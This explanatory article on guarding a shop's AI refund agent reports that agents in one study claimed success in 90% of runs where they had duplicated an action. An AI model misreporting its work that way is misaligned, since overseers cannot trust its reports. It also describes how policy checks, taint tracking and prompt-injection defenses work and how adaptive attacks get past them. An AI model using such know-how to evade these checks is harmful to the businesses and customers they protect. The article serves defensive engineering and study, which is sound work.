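Rotation means replacing a key regularly so that a stolen copy eventually stops working, even if nobody noticed the theft. The shop registers the agent's new key alongside the old one, switches the agent over, confirms that nothing still uses the old key, and deletes it. With a shared service account, the shop has to find and update every program that uses the login, which makes it very tempting to postpone rotation.

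Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. An order system that checks only a token's signature and expiry will still accept a cancelled token, so a stolen five-minute token may work for up to five minutes after someone cancels it. The order system can avoid this by checking each token with the authorization server, but that slows down every call, and refunds stop whenever the server is down. A shop might accept the revocation delay for order lookups but check with the server before every refund.

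If the refund agent starts paying the wrong customers, staff can disable its registration so that the authorization server stops issuing it tokens. The order system also rejects any call that names the refund agent, in case an earlier token is still valid. The parcel-tracking agent has its own identity, so it keeps working, as do the staff's own tools.

Disabling the agent does not stop refunds that are already waiting for approval, because the payment program pays them under its own identity. If staff approved one at 2:15 p.m., the shop would still pay it. The payment program should therefore hold every refund the disabled agent requested until someone has checked it.

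The agent may also have accounts with other companies, such as the shop's payments provider. Booth and colleagues suggest that a standard called SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts, could help revoke an agent's identity across systems. The shop should still test that the removal works, because in Beede's test attacks, access to GitHub persisted even after someone had explicitly disconnected it. The shop can disable a test agent, then try to pay a one-cent refund with each of its old access token, refresh token and private key, and confirm that all three attempts fail.

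## Turning a written policy into rules a program can check

An access token can limit the agent to one refund of up to $180 on order 8816, but it can't settle whether the shop's policy allows that refund today. A policy check can, once someone has turned the policy into rules that software can evaluate. Suppose the shop's staff handbook contains this paragraph:

> Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery. Look up the order before refunding it. Refund only orders on the customer's own account, and get the customer's agreement to the amount and destination first. Never refund more than the customer paid. Refunds go to the original payment method, but staff may approve a gift card where appropriate. Never pay a refund into a bank account that a customer gives in the chat.

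A new employee could follow the written policy on their first day, but a program needs tests that come out true or false. Different sentences in the policy need different kinds of test.

### Sorting the sentences

| Policy text | Kind of rule | What the program can test |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than the customer paid | Arguments (the inputs to the tool call) | The amount is above zero and no higher than the payment |
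| Within 30 days of delivery | Current state | The request date minus the delivery date is 30 or less |
| Look up the order first | Order of events | The log holds an earlier, successful lookup of this order |
| The customer's own account, with their agreement | Ownership and consent | The order belongs to the signed-in account, and the customer has approved this exact refund |
| Never into a bank account given in the chat | Outright ban | The destination is not such an account, whoever approves it |
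| A gift card where appropriate | Judgment | Only whether a member of staff has approved it |

The handbook also leaves out the rule against refunding the same order twice, which no employee would need to be told. The first test should therefore add any earlier refunds to the new amount before comparing the total with the payment.

"Where appropriate" is harder to check. The shop could replace it with a fact, such as "when the original card has closed", or leave the decision to staff and have the program check for their approval. It could also use a second-model check, in which another language model judges whether the action follows policy. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that supports this, in which code handles the sequence and the data, and a model answers narrowly worded questions that code cannot. The model then judges only one condition, but a persuasive customer may still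 influence its answer.

Conditions that appear only in conversation cause similar problems. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that one published set of airline rules searches messages for listed keywords, but a customer can easily say the same thing in other words.

### The $180 refund, rule by rule

Suppose the customer with account 4471 has signed in and the agent has looked up order 8816. The agent could propose a $180 refund to the original bank card or to a gift card. The shop requires a confirmation record for either refund, which is stored, single-use proof that the customer approved one exact action. Assume the customer has approved whichever refund the agent proposes.

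| Rule | Facts from the shop's systems | Bank card | Gift card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total refunds do not exceed the payment | $180 paid, nothing refunded | Holds | Holds |
| The request came within 30 days of delivery | 20 days | Holds | Holds |
| The agent has looked up this order | Lookup in the log | Holds | Holds |
| The order belongs to the signed-in account | Both are account 4471 | Holds | Holds |
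| An unused confirmation record matches the call | Same order, amount and destination | Holds | Holds |
| The refund goes to the original payment method, or staff have approved a gift card | Paid by bank card, no approval | Holds | **Fails** |
| Ban on bank accounts given in the chat | Neither destination is one | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The software blocks the gift card if any rule fails. It can report the failed rule to the agent, which can then offer the bank card or ask staff for approval. If staff approve, the same call passes.

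None of these rules covers the week-long hold on sending gift card codes to a newly changed email address. The shop should add that hold to both the program and the handbook, or staff and software will follow different policies.

### LeanGuard's decision rule

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for combining such tests. The system, released in November, checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that can also be used to check mathematical proofs.

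The policy contains permits, requirements and forbids. A permit marks a kind of call that the agent may make. A requirement must hold whenever it applies. A forbid blocks a call even if everything else is in order. Let c stand for the proposed call together with the facts about it and the history of earlier events. If p, r and f are the permits, requirements and forbids that apply, then:

allow(c) ⇔ (p₁(c) ∨ p₂(c) ∨ …) ∧ (r₁(c) ∧ r₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁(c) ∧ ¬f₂(c) ∧ …) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

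The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In words, LeanGuard allows a call exactly when at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid applies, and the software can evaluate all the relevant rules without an error, such as a missing fact.

For the $180 refund, the permit might let the agent issue refunds to signed-in customers. The first six rules in the table are requirements and the last is a forbid. The gift card fails one requirement, so the whole expression is false, and adding more permits would not change that. If the shop adds a new tool and forgets to write rules for it, no permit holds and the agent can't use the tool.

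The last term guards against the easy mistake of treating missing data as evidence that a ban doesn't apply. Suppose the shop bans refunds on orders under fraud investigation, and the fraud system is down. A program that makes this mistake finds no investigation on record and pays the refund. LeanGuard treats a missing fact as an error and denies the call, so an outage in the fraud system also stops legitimate refunds.

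Rules about the sequence of events require a record of earlier events. LeanGuard can test whether something happened at the previous relevant event, whether it has ever happened, or whether a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. A rule can limit the test to a period of time or to events about the same order. With the second limit, looking up order 8815 doesn't count as looking up order 8816.

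### Where the facts come from

LeanGuard takes the facts from the company's own systems just before each decision. If the model supplied the delivery date instead, a mistaken or manipulated model could make any order look 20 days old. Text inside a tool's result does not count as evidence, so a note on the order that a manager approved the gift card does not satisfy the approval rule.

That last restriction matters because the note may sit in the same database as the delivery date. The delivery company's system fills in the date, but a customer may be able to get text into the note. A fact should come from a field that only a trusted program or an authorized person can set.

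AWS's blog post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows how easily a rule's author can overlook this. Cedar is AWS's open-source policy language. The post warns that the model supplies the inputs to a tool call, whereas a customer's membership tier can come from a signed token that the model can't alter. Yet one of its sample rules, which denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, takes that date from the tool's inputs. If the model entered yesterday's date for a year-old order, the rule wouldn't block the refund. The tool should instead accept only an order number, and the shop's code should look up the date.

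A correct fact can also go out of date within milliseconds if the agent sends two identical refund calls at once. Like ToolFence, LeanGuard records a reservation before running the first call, which blocks the second even while the outcome of the first is unknown.

### Compiling a document into guard code

Writing all these rules by hand takes time, so several groups have tried to automate it. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, EMNLP 2025 industry track) describes an IBM Research system that turns a policy document into guard code, which runs just before a tool and can block it.

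The first phase takes place before the agent serves any customers. A language model finds the passages in the policy document that govern each tool and splits them into small rules. For an airline's cancellation tool, one rule might cover the first 24 hours after booking and another the need for travel insurance. The model also writes example requests that obey or break each rule, and sets aside rules that a program couldn't check with the information available. The system then turns the examples into tests, and a model writes the guard code and revises it until the code passes or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

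In the second phase, while the agent is working, the guard checks the inputs and the conversation before each tool call. It can also look up other data with read-only tools. If the call would break a rule, the guard blocks it and returns the reason so that the agent can revise its plan.

Both steps of the first phase lost some of the policy. GPT-4o, which had the joint-best overall score at matching passages to tools, found 77% of the passages that the researchers had marked as relevant. They note that deleting an irrelevant passage is easier for a reviewer than noticing a missing one. They also wrote 61 tests of their own for the finished guards. GPT-4.1's code passed 82% of them on average when people had matched the passages to tools and 75% when GPT-4o had. Newer models would probably do better, but the IBM policy was also short, and adding unrelated retail rules to the end of it lowered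 GPT-4o's matching score from 0.80 to 0.65.

The guards still helped on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The tasks come from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. With the guards, the agent's pass^1 rose from 0.450 to 0.685, and its pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. Showing the agent the whole policy again before each action raised pass^10 only to 0.273.

A guard of this kind can block a refund that breaks the policy, but it can't make the agent issue one that the customer is owed. Code that blocked every refund would pass any test that used only forbidden refund requests, so the shop needs to test permitted requests too.

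The method is also available in Langflow, a tool for building agents. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates guard code from rules written in ordinary language. In Langflow's walkthrough, the developer can edit the code and must approve it before it runs.

### Hand-written, drafted and commercial rules

People who write rules by hand tend to cover only part of a long policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, worked with an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had already written checks by hand for 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues had one model draft Cedar rules, used software to find syntax errors and contradictions, and had another model compare the drafted rules with the written policy.

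The generated rules covered more of the policy, but they also blocked between 94% and 100% of the ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues count this high block rate as evidence of broader coverage, but they did not measure whether agents could still do their work. They warn that overly strict rules can lead developers to switch the protection off, and at these block rates a shop's developers would probably do so quickly.

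Sankar and colleagues had a model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand. Their policies for retail, airline and telecom agents contain 45 rules for 43 tools. The retail policy is 97 lines of code, plus some shared definitions, so someone who knows the returns policy could review it with a programmer in an afternoon.

Language models can now draft these rules for very little money, and most of the work is checking whether the drafts are right. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared 16 hand-written airline rules with 10 drafted by a small model run locally and 14 drafted by a frontier model for $1.02. Task success was similar with all three sets, although 50 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

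Commercial policy languages help with part of that work. A Cedar rule against refunds above $200 looks roughly like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 200 };
```

In a Cedar rule, the principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is what they want to use. Cedar denies everything that no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides any permit rule. AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore Policy, a service that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call, and hides tools that the rules would always deny. Strands Agents, AWS's framework for building agents, also has a built-in Cedar check. *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026) describes a trial of that check in July.

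Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which lets software analyze a set of rules mathematically. The analysis can find a rule that no request could satisfy, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. It can also find conflicts. In one of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for them, so the first rule has no effect. The analysis can't detect that someone typed $500 where the handbook has $50.

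Companies can write Cedar rules themselves or have AWS's software translate them from English. AWS's guide to the translator, *Writing policies in natural language*, tells authors to replace "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure such as "less than $10,000". The figure makes the rule testable, but choosing it settles a question the original policy left open, so somebody with authority over refunds should choose it.

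Cedar's more serious limitation for refunds is that it evaluates one request at a time. Three $90 refunds can each pass a $100 limit, even though they total $270. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this as a general failure in automated workflows, in which every step passes its own check but the workflow as a whole breaks the policy.

In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can depend on earlier actions. A Dogwood rule can require a prior approval, count calls or add up amounts. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a pitfall that AWS points out. Suppose a rule caps transfers at $5,000 in total, and an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes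 the rule add up requested transfers instead, and it then denies the third.

Using rules about history also means losing Cedar's mathematical analysis. In AgentCore, according to AWS's product documentation, *Temporal policies*, such a rule can look back at most 24 hours and only within one session. The calling program supplies the session's identifier, and each new session starts a new count. The shop's rolling 30-day cap for each customer therefore has to stay in its own refund code, which keeps totals across conversations.

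### Which rules stop the most calls

Sankar and colleagues counted the calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench. They ran five models on 278 tasks, once with a bare refusal after each blocked call and once with an explanation. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in total:

| Kind of failure | Calls | Most common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | 572 | The customer had not confirmed the action (338), or the record wasn't theirs (268) |
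| Invalid call | 551 | Telecom agents tried to operate the customer's own phone |
| Wrong order of events | 411 | The agent acted before authenticating the customer or reading the record |
| Prohibition | 313 | Mostly airline rules on cancellations, flight changes, bookings and compensation |
| Wrong current state | 157 | For example, the agent requested payment of a bill that wasn't overdue |
| Software fault | 72 | The checking software failed on the precision of a price |

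The rows add up to 2,076 because one call can fail in several ways. For example, an agent might try to cancel a stranger's booking without looking it up or getting confirmation. The counts also include repeated attempts. With bare refusals, one of the smaller models made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 different actions.

These proportions are unlikely to hold for a shop, because all five models were fairly small Qwen models and most of the invalid calls involved the customer's phone tools in τ²-bench. Authorization failures are more likely to remain common, since every refund and account change needs an owner and usually a confirmation. A check limited to amounts and dates would miss all of these authorization failures.

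The prohibitions include 65 returns, and LeanGuard later proves that the policy would have allowed 64 of them if the refund had gone to the original payment method. The $180 gift card request needs the same correction. Software could make it automatically, but a customer who asked for a gift card should have the chance to accept or refuse the change.

### When the rules misstate the policy

LeanGuard comes with a proof that, for any history of events, it allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal rules. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not catch errors or omissions in translating the written policy into those rules. For example, the proof would still be valid if someone had typed 300 days instead of 30. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, state that their own system's guarantee also holds only if the rules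 express what the user intended and the facts are accurate.

To prove that the rules match the handbook, one would have to show that the two agree on every decision in every situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous. For example, an airline's policy may require confirmation before a change without saying whether one "yes" can cover three changes that the agent has just listed. Yu and colleagues measured an airline agent under both readings. It broke the policy in 66.3% of its write actions if each change needed its own "yes", and in 36.8% if one could cover the list. The airline has to decide which reading it meant, because better code can't settle that.

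Other errors make the rules stricter than the text. The model that drafted rules for NOMOS turned a retail policy's instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past authentication. It also turned a telecom policy's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue.

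NOMOS repairs the first kind of error automatically by comparing each rule with the list of tools. Without such comparisons, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules in one test could not have worked. The reversed billing rule passed these comparisons because it was workable. Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended well.

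A subtler mistake remained after all of this. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets those passengers upgrade their cabin. The drafted rule blocked the upgrades too. The researchers' hand-written reference rule had the same error, so comparing the two could not reveal it. A separate review by another model led the researchers to the mistake.

People can also make a rule stricter on purpose. Two of LeanGuard's rules go beyond the benchmark's policy, and together they stopped 164 calls that no other rule would have blocked. One limits how often an agent can modify a retail order. A shop may have good reasons for such a rule, but a customer who reads the published policy could fairly object to the refusal.

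Rules that are looser than the written policy are harder to notice because nobody complains about them. NOMOS's retail rules didn't restrict where a refund could go, so they let through refunds to cards that the policy didn't allow. The researchers' hand-written checker had missed the same violation until they audited it. In the shop's case, such a gap would release the $180 gift card without staff approval, even though the request passed every other rule.

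A correct rule can also become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 on January 1 and updates the handbook but not the program. The agent may keep paying refunds the shop no longer offers. If the program then applies the 14-day limit to every order, it will refuse some customers who bought in December, when the shop still promised 30 days. Each version of a rule therefore needs a start date, and the program should choose the version by the date of the order. The log should record which version the program used.

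When a company adds or updates an AgentCore rule that depends on earlier actions, AWS ends the open sessions, and new ones start with an empty history. Approvals given in the old sessions no longer count, so the agent has to ask for them again. This is inconvenient but safer than judging old events by new rules.

Even a careful reader can misjudge a small edit. In an example from AWS, a rule denies bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition so that the rule applies only to orders over 200 units. The new version is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount that the old version denied. Cedar's analysis compares the two versions and labels the new one "more permissive", so the person approving the edit at least knows what to ask about.

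## Blocking forbidden actions before they run

A rule against refunds after 30 days protects the shop only if software applies it to every refund before the money moves. Suppose the customer has approved a $180 refund on order 8816 to the original bank card. Under the protocol that Sankar and colleagues describe for LeanGuard, the refund would go through six steps:

1. The model proposes the refund, and the shop's code holds the call instead of running it.
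2. The code collects the facts from the order, payment and login systems and gives this snapshot a version number.
3. The policy check applies the rules to the call and those facts, and allows or denies it.
4. If it allows the call, the software writes a reservation in its log: a $180 refund on order 8816 is in progress.
5. The code sends the refund to the payment system.
6. The code records whether the refund succeeded, failed or has an unknown outcome.

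A denied call stops at step 3, and the model receives the refusal as text, like any other tool result.

The facts can change between steps 2 and 5, for instance if a fraud investigator freezes the order. The version number lets the order system detect this and refuse a refund based on an outdated snapshot.

The reservation comes before the payment, so an identical second call fails even while the first is in progress. In LeanGuard, an action with an unknown outcome keeps its reservation and any quota it used. A $180 refund that may or may not have gone through would still count toward the customer's $200 cap.

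### When the payment system doesn't answer

Suppose the shop's code sends the refund request and gets no reply. The request may be lost or still on its way, or the payment system may have paid the refund and only the reply got lost.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how nine recent models handle such failures, using simulated billing, email and other services. When an action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked what had happened before trying again. But when the original request was still on its way, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, the model sent a new request, and both requests went through. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%, and the model received no error.

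Better reasoning can't fully prevent duplicate actions. A model that always finishes the job must resend a lost request within some time T. If the original request is only delayed, but takes longer than T to show up in a lookup, the model sees the same evidence as if it had been lost, so it resends the request and the action happens twice. Li proves that lookups cannot prevent such duplicates unless the delay has a known limit. Waiting helps if that limit is short. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking still left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

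The better remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program sends with a request. The service carries out only one request per label and answers any repeat with the original result. When Li let every write action accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. The shop's code should therefore create the key when it makes the reservation and reuse it for every retry, without involving the model.

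Li's simulated billing service treats a repeated refund of the same charge as a single refund. Duplicating a gift card does more harm, because the two codes are each worth $180. The shop should also check the outcome in the payment system rather than rely on the agent's report, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

### Every route to the refund

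The six steps protect the shop only if every refund has to go through them. Millstone and colleagues point out that removing a tool from the list given to the model is not enough, because a program may still be able to call it.

FORGE, the policy check that Palumbo and colleagues built, intercepts calls in the part of the agent's software that runs tools and in the common code libraries that send web requests. It covers the libraries because a tool's own code may contact an outside service directly. FORGE can't check calls that bypass both places, so its guarantee depends on the developers having found every route a call can take.

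τ²-bench makes this easier than most companies' systems do, because all of an agent's tool calls pass through one function. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a check inserted there for the airline tasks. It was needed because the simulated booking system does not enforce its own cancellation rules, as the written policy warns twice. If the agent asks to cancel a ticket that the policy says it can't, the booking system may simply do it.

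A shop may be able to issue refunds through the agent's tool, an overnight program, a staff screen and the payments company's website. The simplest way to make sure the agent's refunds are checked is to keep the payment credential in the program that runs after the check. The shop can then try a forbidden refund through each route it knows about to see whether any goes through. For example, it could use an order delivered 31 days ago if the policy allows refunds for only 30 days.

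### Instructions compared with an outside check

Blocking forbidden actions takes more work than adding an instruction to the prompt, so it matters how well an instruction works by itself. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared written instructions with an outside check. It used 200 requests, each designed to get an agent to use a tool outside its job. For example, an analytics agent might receive a request that only a payments tool could fulfill. The model had to choose one tool from a list of between 71 and 182.

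In one version, the model saw all the tools and got no guidance. In another, the prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade the rest. In the last version, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table gives the share of requests in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
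|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros are automatic, since a model can't choose a tool from a list that doesn't include it. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model names a tool it was never shown. The proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds to handle a request for the tool list.

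The middle column shows that the same instruction nearly solved the problem for Llama but barely helped Qwen, although the two models are about the same size. A company that relies on instructions would have to measure their effect again whenever it changed models. Requests that falsely claimed special authority worked best against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of them without guidance and 22% with the list.

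These figures probably overstate the danger, because the test forced the model to call a tool, when the safest answer was to call none. Uppala also ran 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfill, this time letting the models decline. With only the written list, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, the same as with the proxy. Qwen made none in 35% of cases with the list and 86% with the proxy. A capable model that is free to refuse may therefore need the proxy much less often. None of the three models was close to the most capable available in 2026.

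Removing tools also doesn't work for refunds, because a refund agent needs the refund tool to issue legitimate ones. The proxy can't distinguish a refund on the customer's order from one on a stranger's, so a check has to look at the inputs and the shop's records.

In the trials by Millstone and colleagues, the completion rate was about 22 percentage points higher for agents behind the proxy than for agents with only written instructions, counting only work that exposed no protected data and caused no forbidden change. An outside check can still appear to make agents less useful, because the agents behind the proxy fulfilled fewer requests overall. Much of what the unrestricted agents completed involved breaking a rule.

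### FORGE with three frontier models

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on all 50 airline tasks and all 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench. They used Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and ran each task four times with FORGE and four times without. The agents' prompts included the written policy in both cases, so the comparison shows what the check adds to instructions.

| Model and tasks | pass^1 without FORGE | pass^1 with FORGE | pass^4 without FORGE | pass^4 with FORGE |
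|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, airline | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude, retail | 88.4% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT, airline | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT, retail | 82.9% | 86.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini, airline | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini, retail | 87.5% | 87.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| **Average, airline** | **74.7%** | **81.5%** | **58.0%** | **67.3%** |
| **Average, retail** | **86.3%** | **87.4%** | **71.9%** | **74.6%** |

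Gemini passed all four attempts on 38 airline tasks without FORGE and on 34 with it. The drop looks like chance rather than an effect of FORGE, which never blocked anything in the tasks that account for the difference.

By the same reasoning, some of GPT's gain was chance. GPT went from 17 airline tasks to 31, but FORGE blocked nothing in four of those 14 extra tasks. Across all three models, these chance differences nearly cancel out. In airline tasks where FORGE blocked something, the models passed all four attempts in 6% of cases without it and 52% with it. In retail, the rate rose from 49% to 67%.

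The blocked calls were ordinary mistakes, such as trying to cancel ineligible bookings, add bags that nobody had asked for, or send refunds to the wrong place. Each refusal came with an explanation, which usually helped the agents recover. Agents completed the task in 76% of the airline runs and 82% of the retail runs in which FORGE had blocked a call.

FORGE added little time or expense. With 32 agents working at once, the typical decision took less than a millisecond. The average airline conversation lengthened from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and its cost, including the simulated customer, rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Retail conversations took no longer and cost half a cent more. Most of the added expense probably comes from the extra turns after a refusal.

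Task success also misses some of the violations a check is meant to prevent. Palumbo and colleagues found 17 retail runs without FORGE in which the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids. τ²-bench gave 13 of them full marks because the final records were correct.

### LeanGuard with five smaller models

The τ²-bench runs in which Sankar and colleagues counted LeanGuard's blocked calls also show its effect on task success. The five Qwen models range from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model attempted each task once with bare refusals, once with reasons and once without LeanGuard.

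Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, and with it they made none. The true number without LeanGuard is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had agreed to each action.

Like Uppala's zeros, LeanGuard's zero follows from the design, since the rules that blocked the calls also defined which calls were forbidden. When Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS, they avoided this circularity by counting violations with a separate set of rules. Sankar and colleagues had a language model read the conversations as a rough independent check. The model found a policy violation in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and reasons. Some of the 6.5% were the model's mistakes, but others involved policies that nobody had turned into rules.

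The protection did not improve task success:

| | Task success |
|---|---|
| Without LeanGuard | 72.7% |
| With LeanGuard, bare refusals | 68.9% |
| With LeanGuard, refusals with reasons | 70.9% |

The drop with bare refusals is too large to attribute to chance, but the smaller drop with reasons could easily be due to chance. Reasons helped agents recover. After a bare refusal, agents repeated the same call and had it blocked again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when they were given the reason. Agents given a reason also more often supplied what was missing, such as the customer's confirmation, and then completed the action.

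However, a shop may not want to explain every refusal, because a thief who learns the fraud limit knows how much to ask for. Millstone and colleagues' system gives the agent only a generic failure message, without policy names or internal reasons. A sensible compromise is to explain the steps an honest customer can complete, such as signing in or confirming the amount, but leave out fraud limits.

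### Why FORGE raised success and LeanGuard did not

A policy check improves task success only if it stops a call that would have spoiled the result and the agent then finds the right one. FORGE had more opportunities to do this than LeanGuard, because it blocked calls in about a tenth of its runs and many of those calls would have gone through. When Sankar and colleagues replayed the conversations without LeanGuard, they found hundreds of calls that broke a rule, but only 33 had changed any records. Most of the others could not have spoiled the result, so blocking them could not improve it much.

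The booking system doesn't check its own cancellation rules, which may also explain why FORGE helped more with airline tasks than with retail tasks. LeanGuard shows a similar pattern. With reasons, success rose by about 2.4 points in airline and telecom but fell by 7.9 points in retail, which accounts for the entire overall decline.

Recovery from a refusal also depends on the model. FORGE's frontier models usually recovered, while the smaller Qwen models later got only 9% of their blocked actions through, even when the refusals gave reasons. Many of those blocked actions should never have gone through, but the Qwen models also gave up on or repeated some that they could have fixed. When a Qwen agent did recover, it completed the task about as often as FORGE's agents.

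Some of LeanGuard's rules were also stricter. LeanGuard required a separate, single-use confirmation for each exact action, whereas FORGE's airline rules accepted a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation. One LeanGuard retail rule went beyond the benchmark's policy. A fault in the checking software also blocked some legitimate calls.

Nobody has run both systems with the same models, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The largest Qwen model's success fell from 77.7% to 71.2% when refusals came with reasons, the biggest drop of the five models, which is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that stronger models benefit more. Much of that drop may be chance, since each task ran only once and most of the tasks the model failed with reasons but passed with bare refusals involved no refusal at all. A shop with a strong model and accurate rules can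 reasonably hope for FORGE's result, but should test this on its own tasks.

### Why instructions don't settle prompt injection

The agents in these tests broke rules by mistake, but in prompt injection someone is trying to make them do it. Telling the model to ignore instructions that appear in documents and records helps. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that work through a computer's command line. Attacks hidden in files and other material succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. On a harder subset, extra instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate models trained to spot harmful text only reduced it to about 44%.

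Attackers can adapt to a defense. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) cites a method of marking untrusted text that cut attack success from above 50% to below 2% on a fixed set of attacks. It also cites research in which attacks designed to beat particular defenses got past eight of them more than half the time. A company that tests its agent only against known attacks may therefore think the agent is much safer than it is.

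Results can also vary a lot between tests. According to *RAISED* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B resists most attacks on the AgentDojo test without any added defense. When Sankar and colleagues ran the same model on DTap, a newer set of attacks, indirect attacks succeeded 28.3% of the time.

A policy check works differently, because it doesn't need to recognize the attack. It has to decide only whether the resulting action is acceptable.

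### Tracking what influenced an action

FORGE bases some of these decisions on a record of what the agent had seen. It stores every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A model's reply gets an arrow from every message in the model's input, because nobody can tell which messages the model used.

The company labels some sources as untrusted, such as outside documents. FORGE then passes the label along the arrows:

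tainted(e) ⇔ untrusted(e) ∨ (some tainted event influenced e)

An action is tainted if anything that influenced it was untrusted, however many steps back. Private data gets a label that spreads in the same way. A rule can then block emails from leaving the company if they are both tainted and influenced by private data.

FORGE can block an action because of what the agent did earlier. For example, if an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a prompt injection, opens a customer's record, and then tries to email an outside address, FORGE blocks the email. Each of these actions could be legitimate by itself, and the wording of the email might look harmless. In a small test of this kind, GPT-4.1-mini leaked secret data in all five attempts, despite an instruction not to. With FORGE, it leaked nothing and still completed its ordinary task every time.

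FORGE would fail to detect an influence if its arrow were missing, and it might block a harmless action because of an unnecessary arrow. Too much blocking is the bigger worry in customer service because the agent reads the customer's words in every conversation. If the shop labels those words untrusted and blocks every write action they influenced, it will never pay a refund.

Tests on AgentDojo give an idea of how much such a strict rule limits an agent. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce two policies on a GPT-4o agent. The stricter policy, from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's input. Their own policy checks the action and its inputs separately. It allows an action if the user requested that kind of action and the destination or target comes from the user's request or a trusted record, even if the agent has also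 read something untrusted.

They compared both policies with a simpler filter, in which a language model reads the user's request and decides in advance which tools the agent may use. All the agents in this table also saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which reduces attacks by itself:

| Added defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
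|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks on each input | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

With neither FORGE nor the repeated request, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time. The 0.9% figure slightly overstates how often attacks succeeded against FORGE, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful calls. If those attacks count as failures whenever FORGE blocked every harmful call, the figure falls to 0.2%. The remaining attacks all worked through the text of the agent's reply, which FORGE did not check. With FORGE, the average run took 7.7 seconds instead of 5.9.

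Checking each input is clearly better than the strict policy, since it allows nearly twice as much useful work for about the same protection. The choice between input checks and the tool filter is closer. The filter lets the agent complete more tasks and is much easier to build, so it might suit an agent whose tools can do little damage. The filter suits a refund agent less well, because an honest request and an attack would both need the refund tool.

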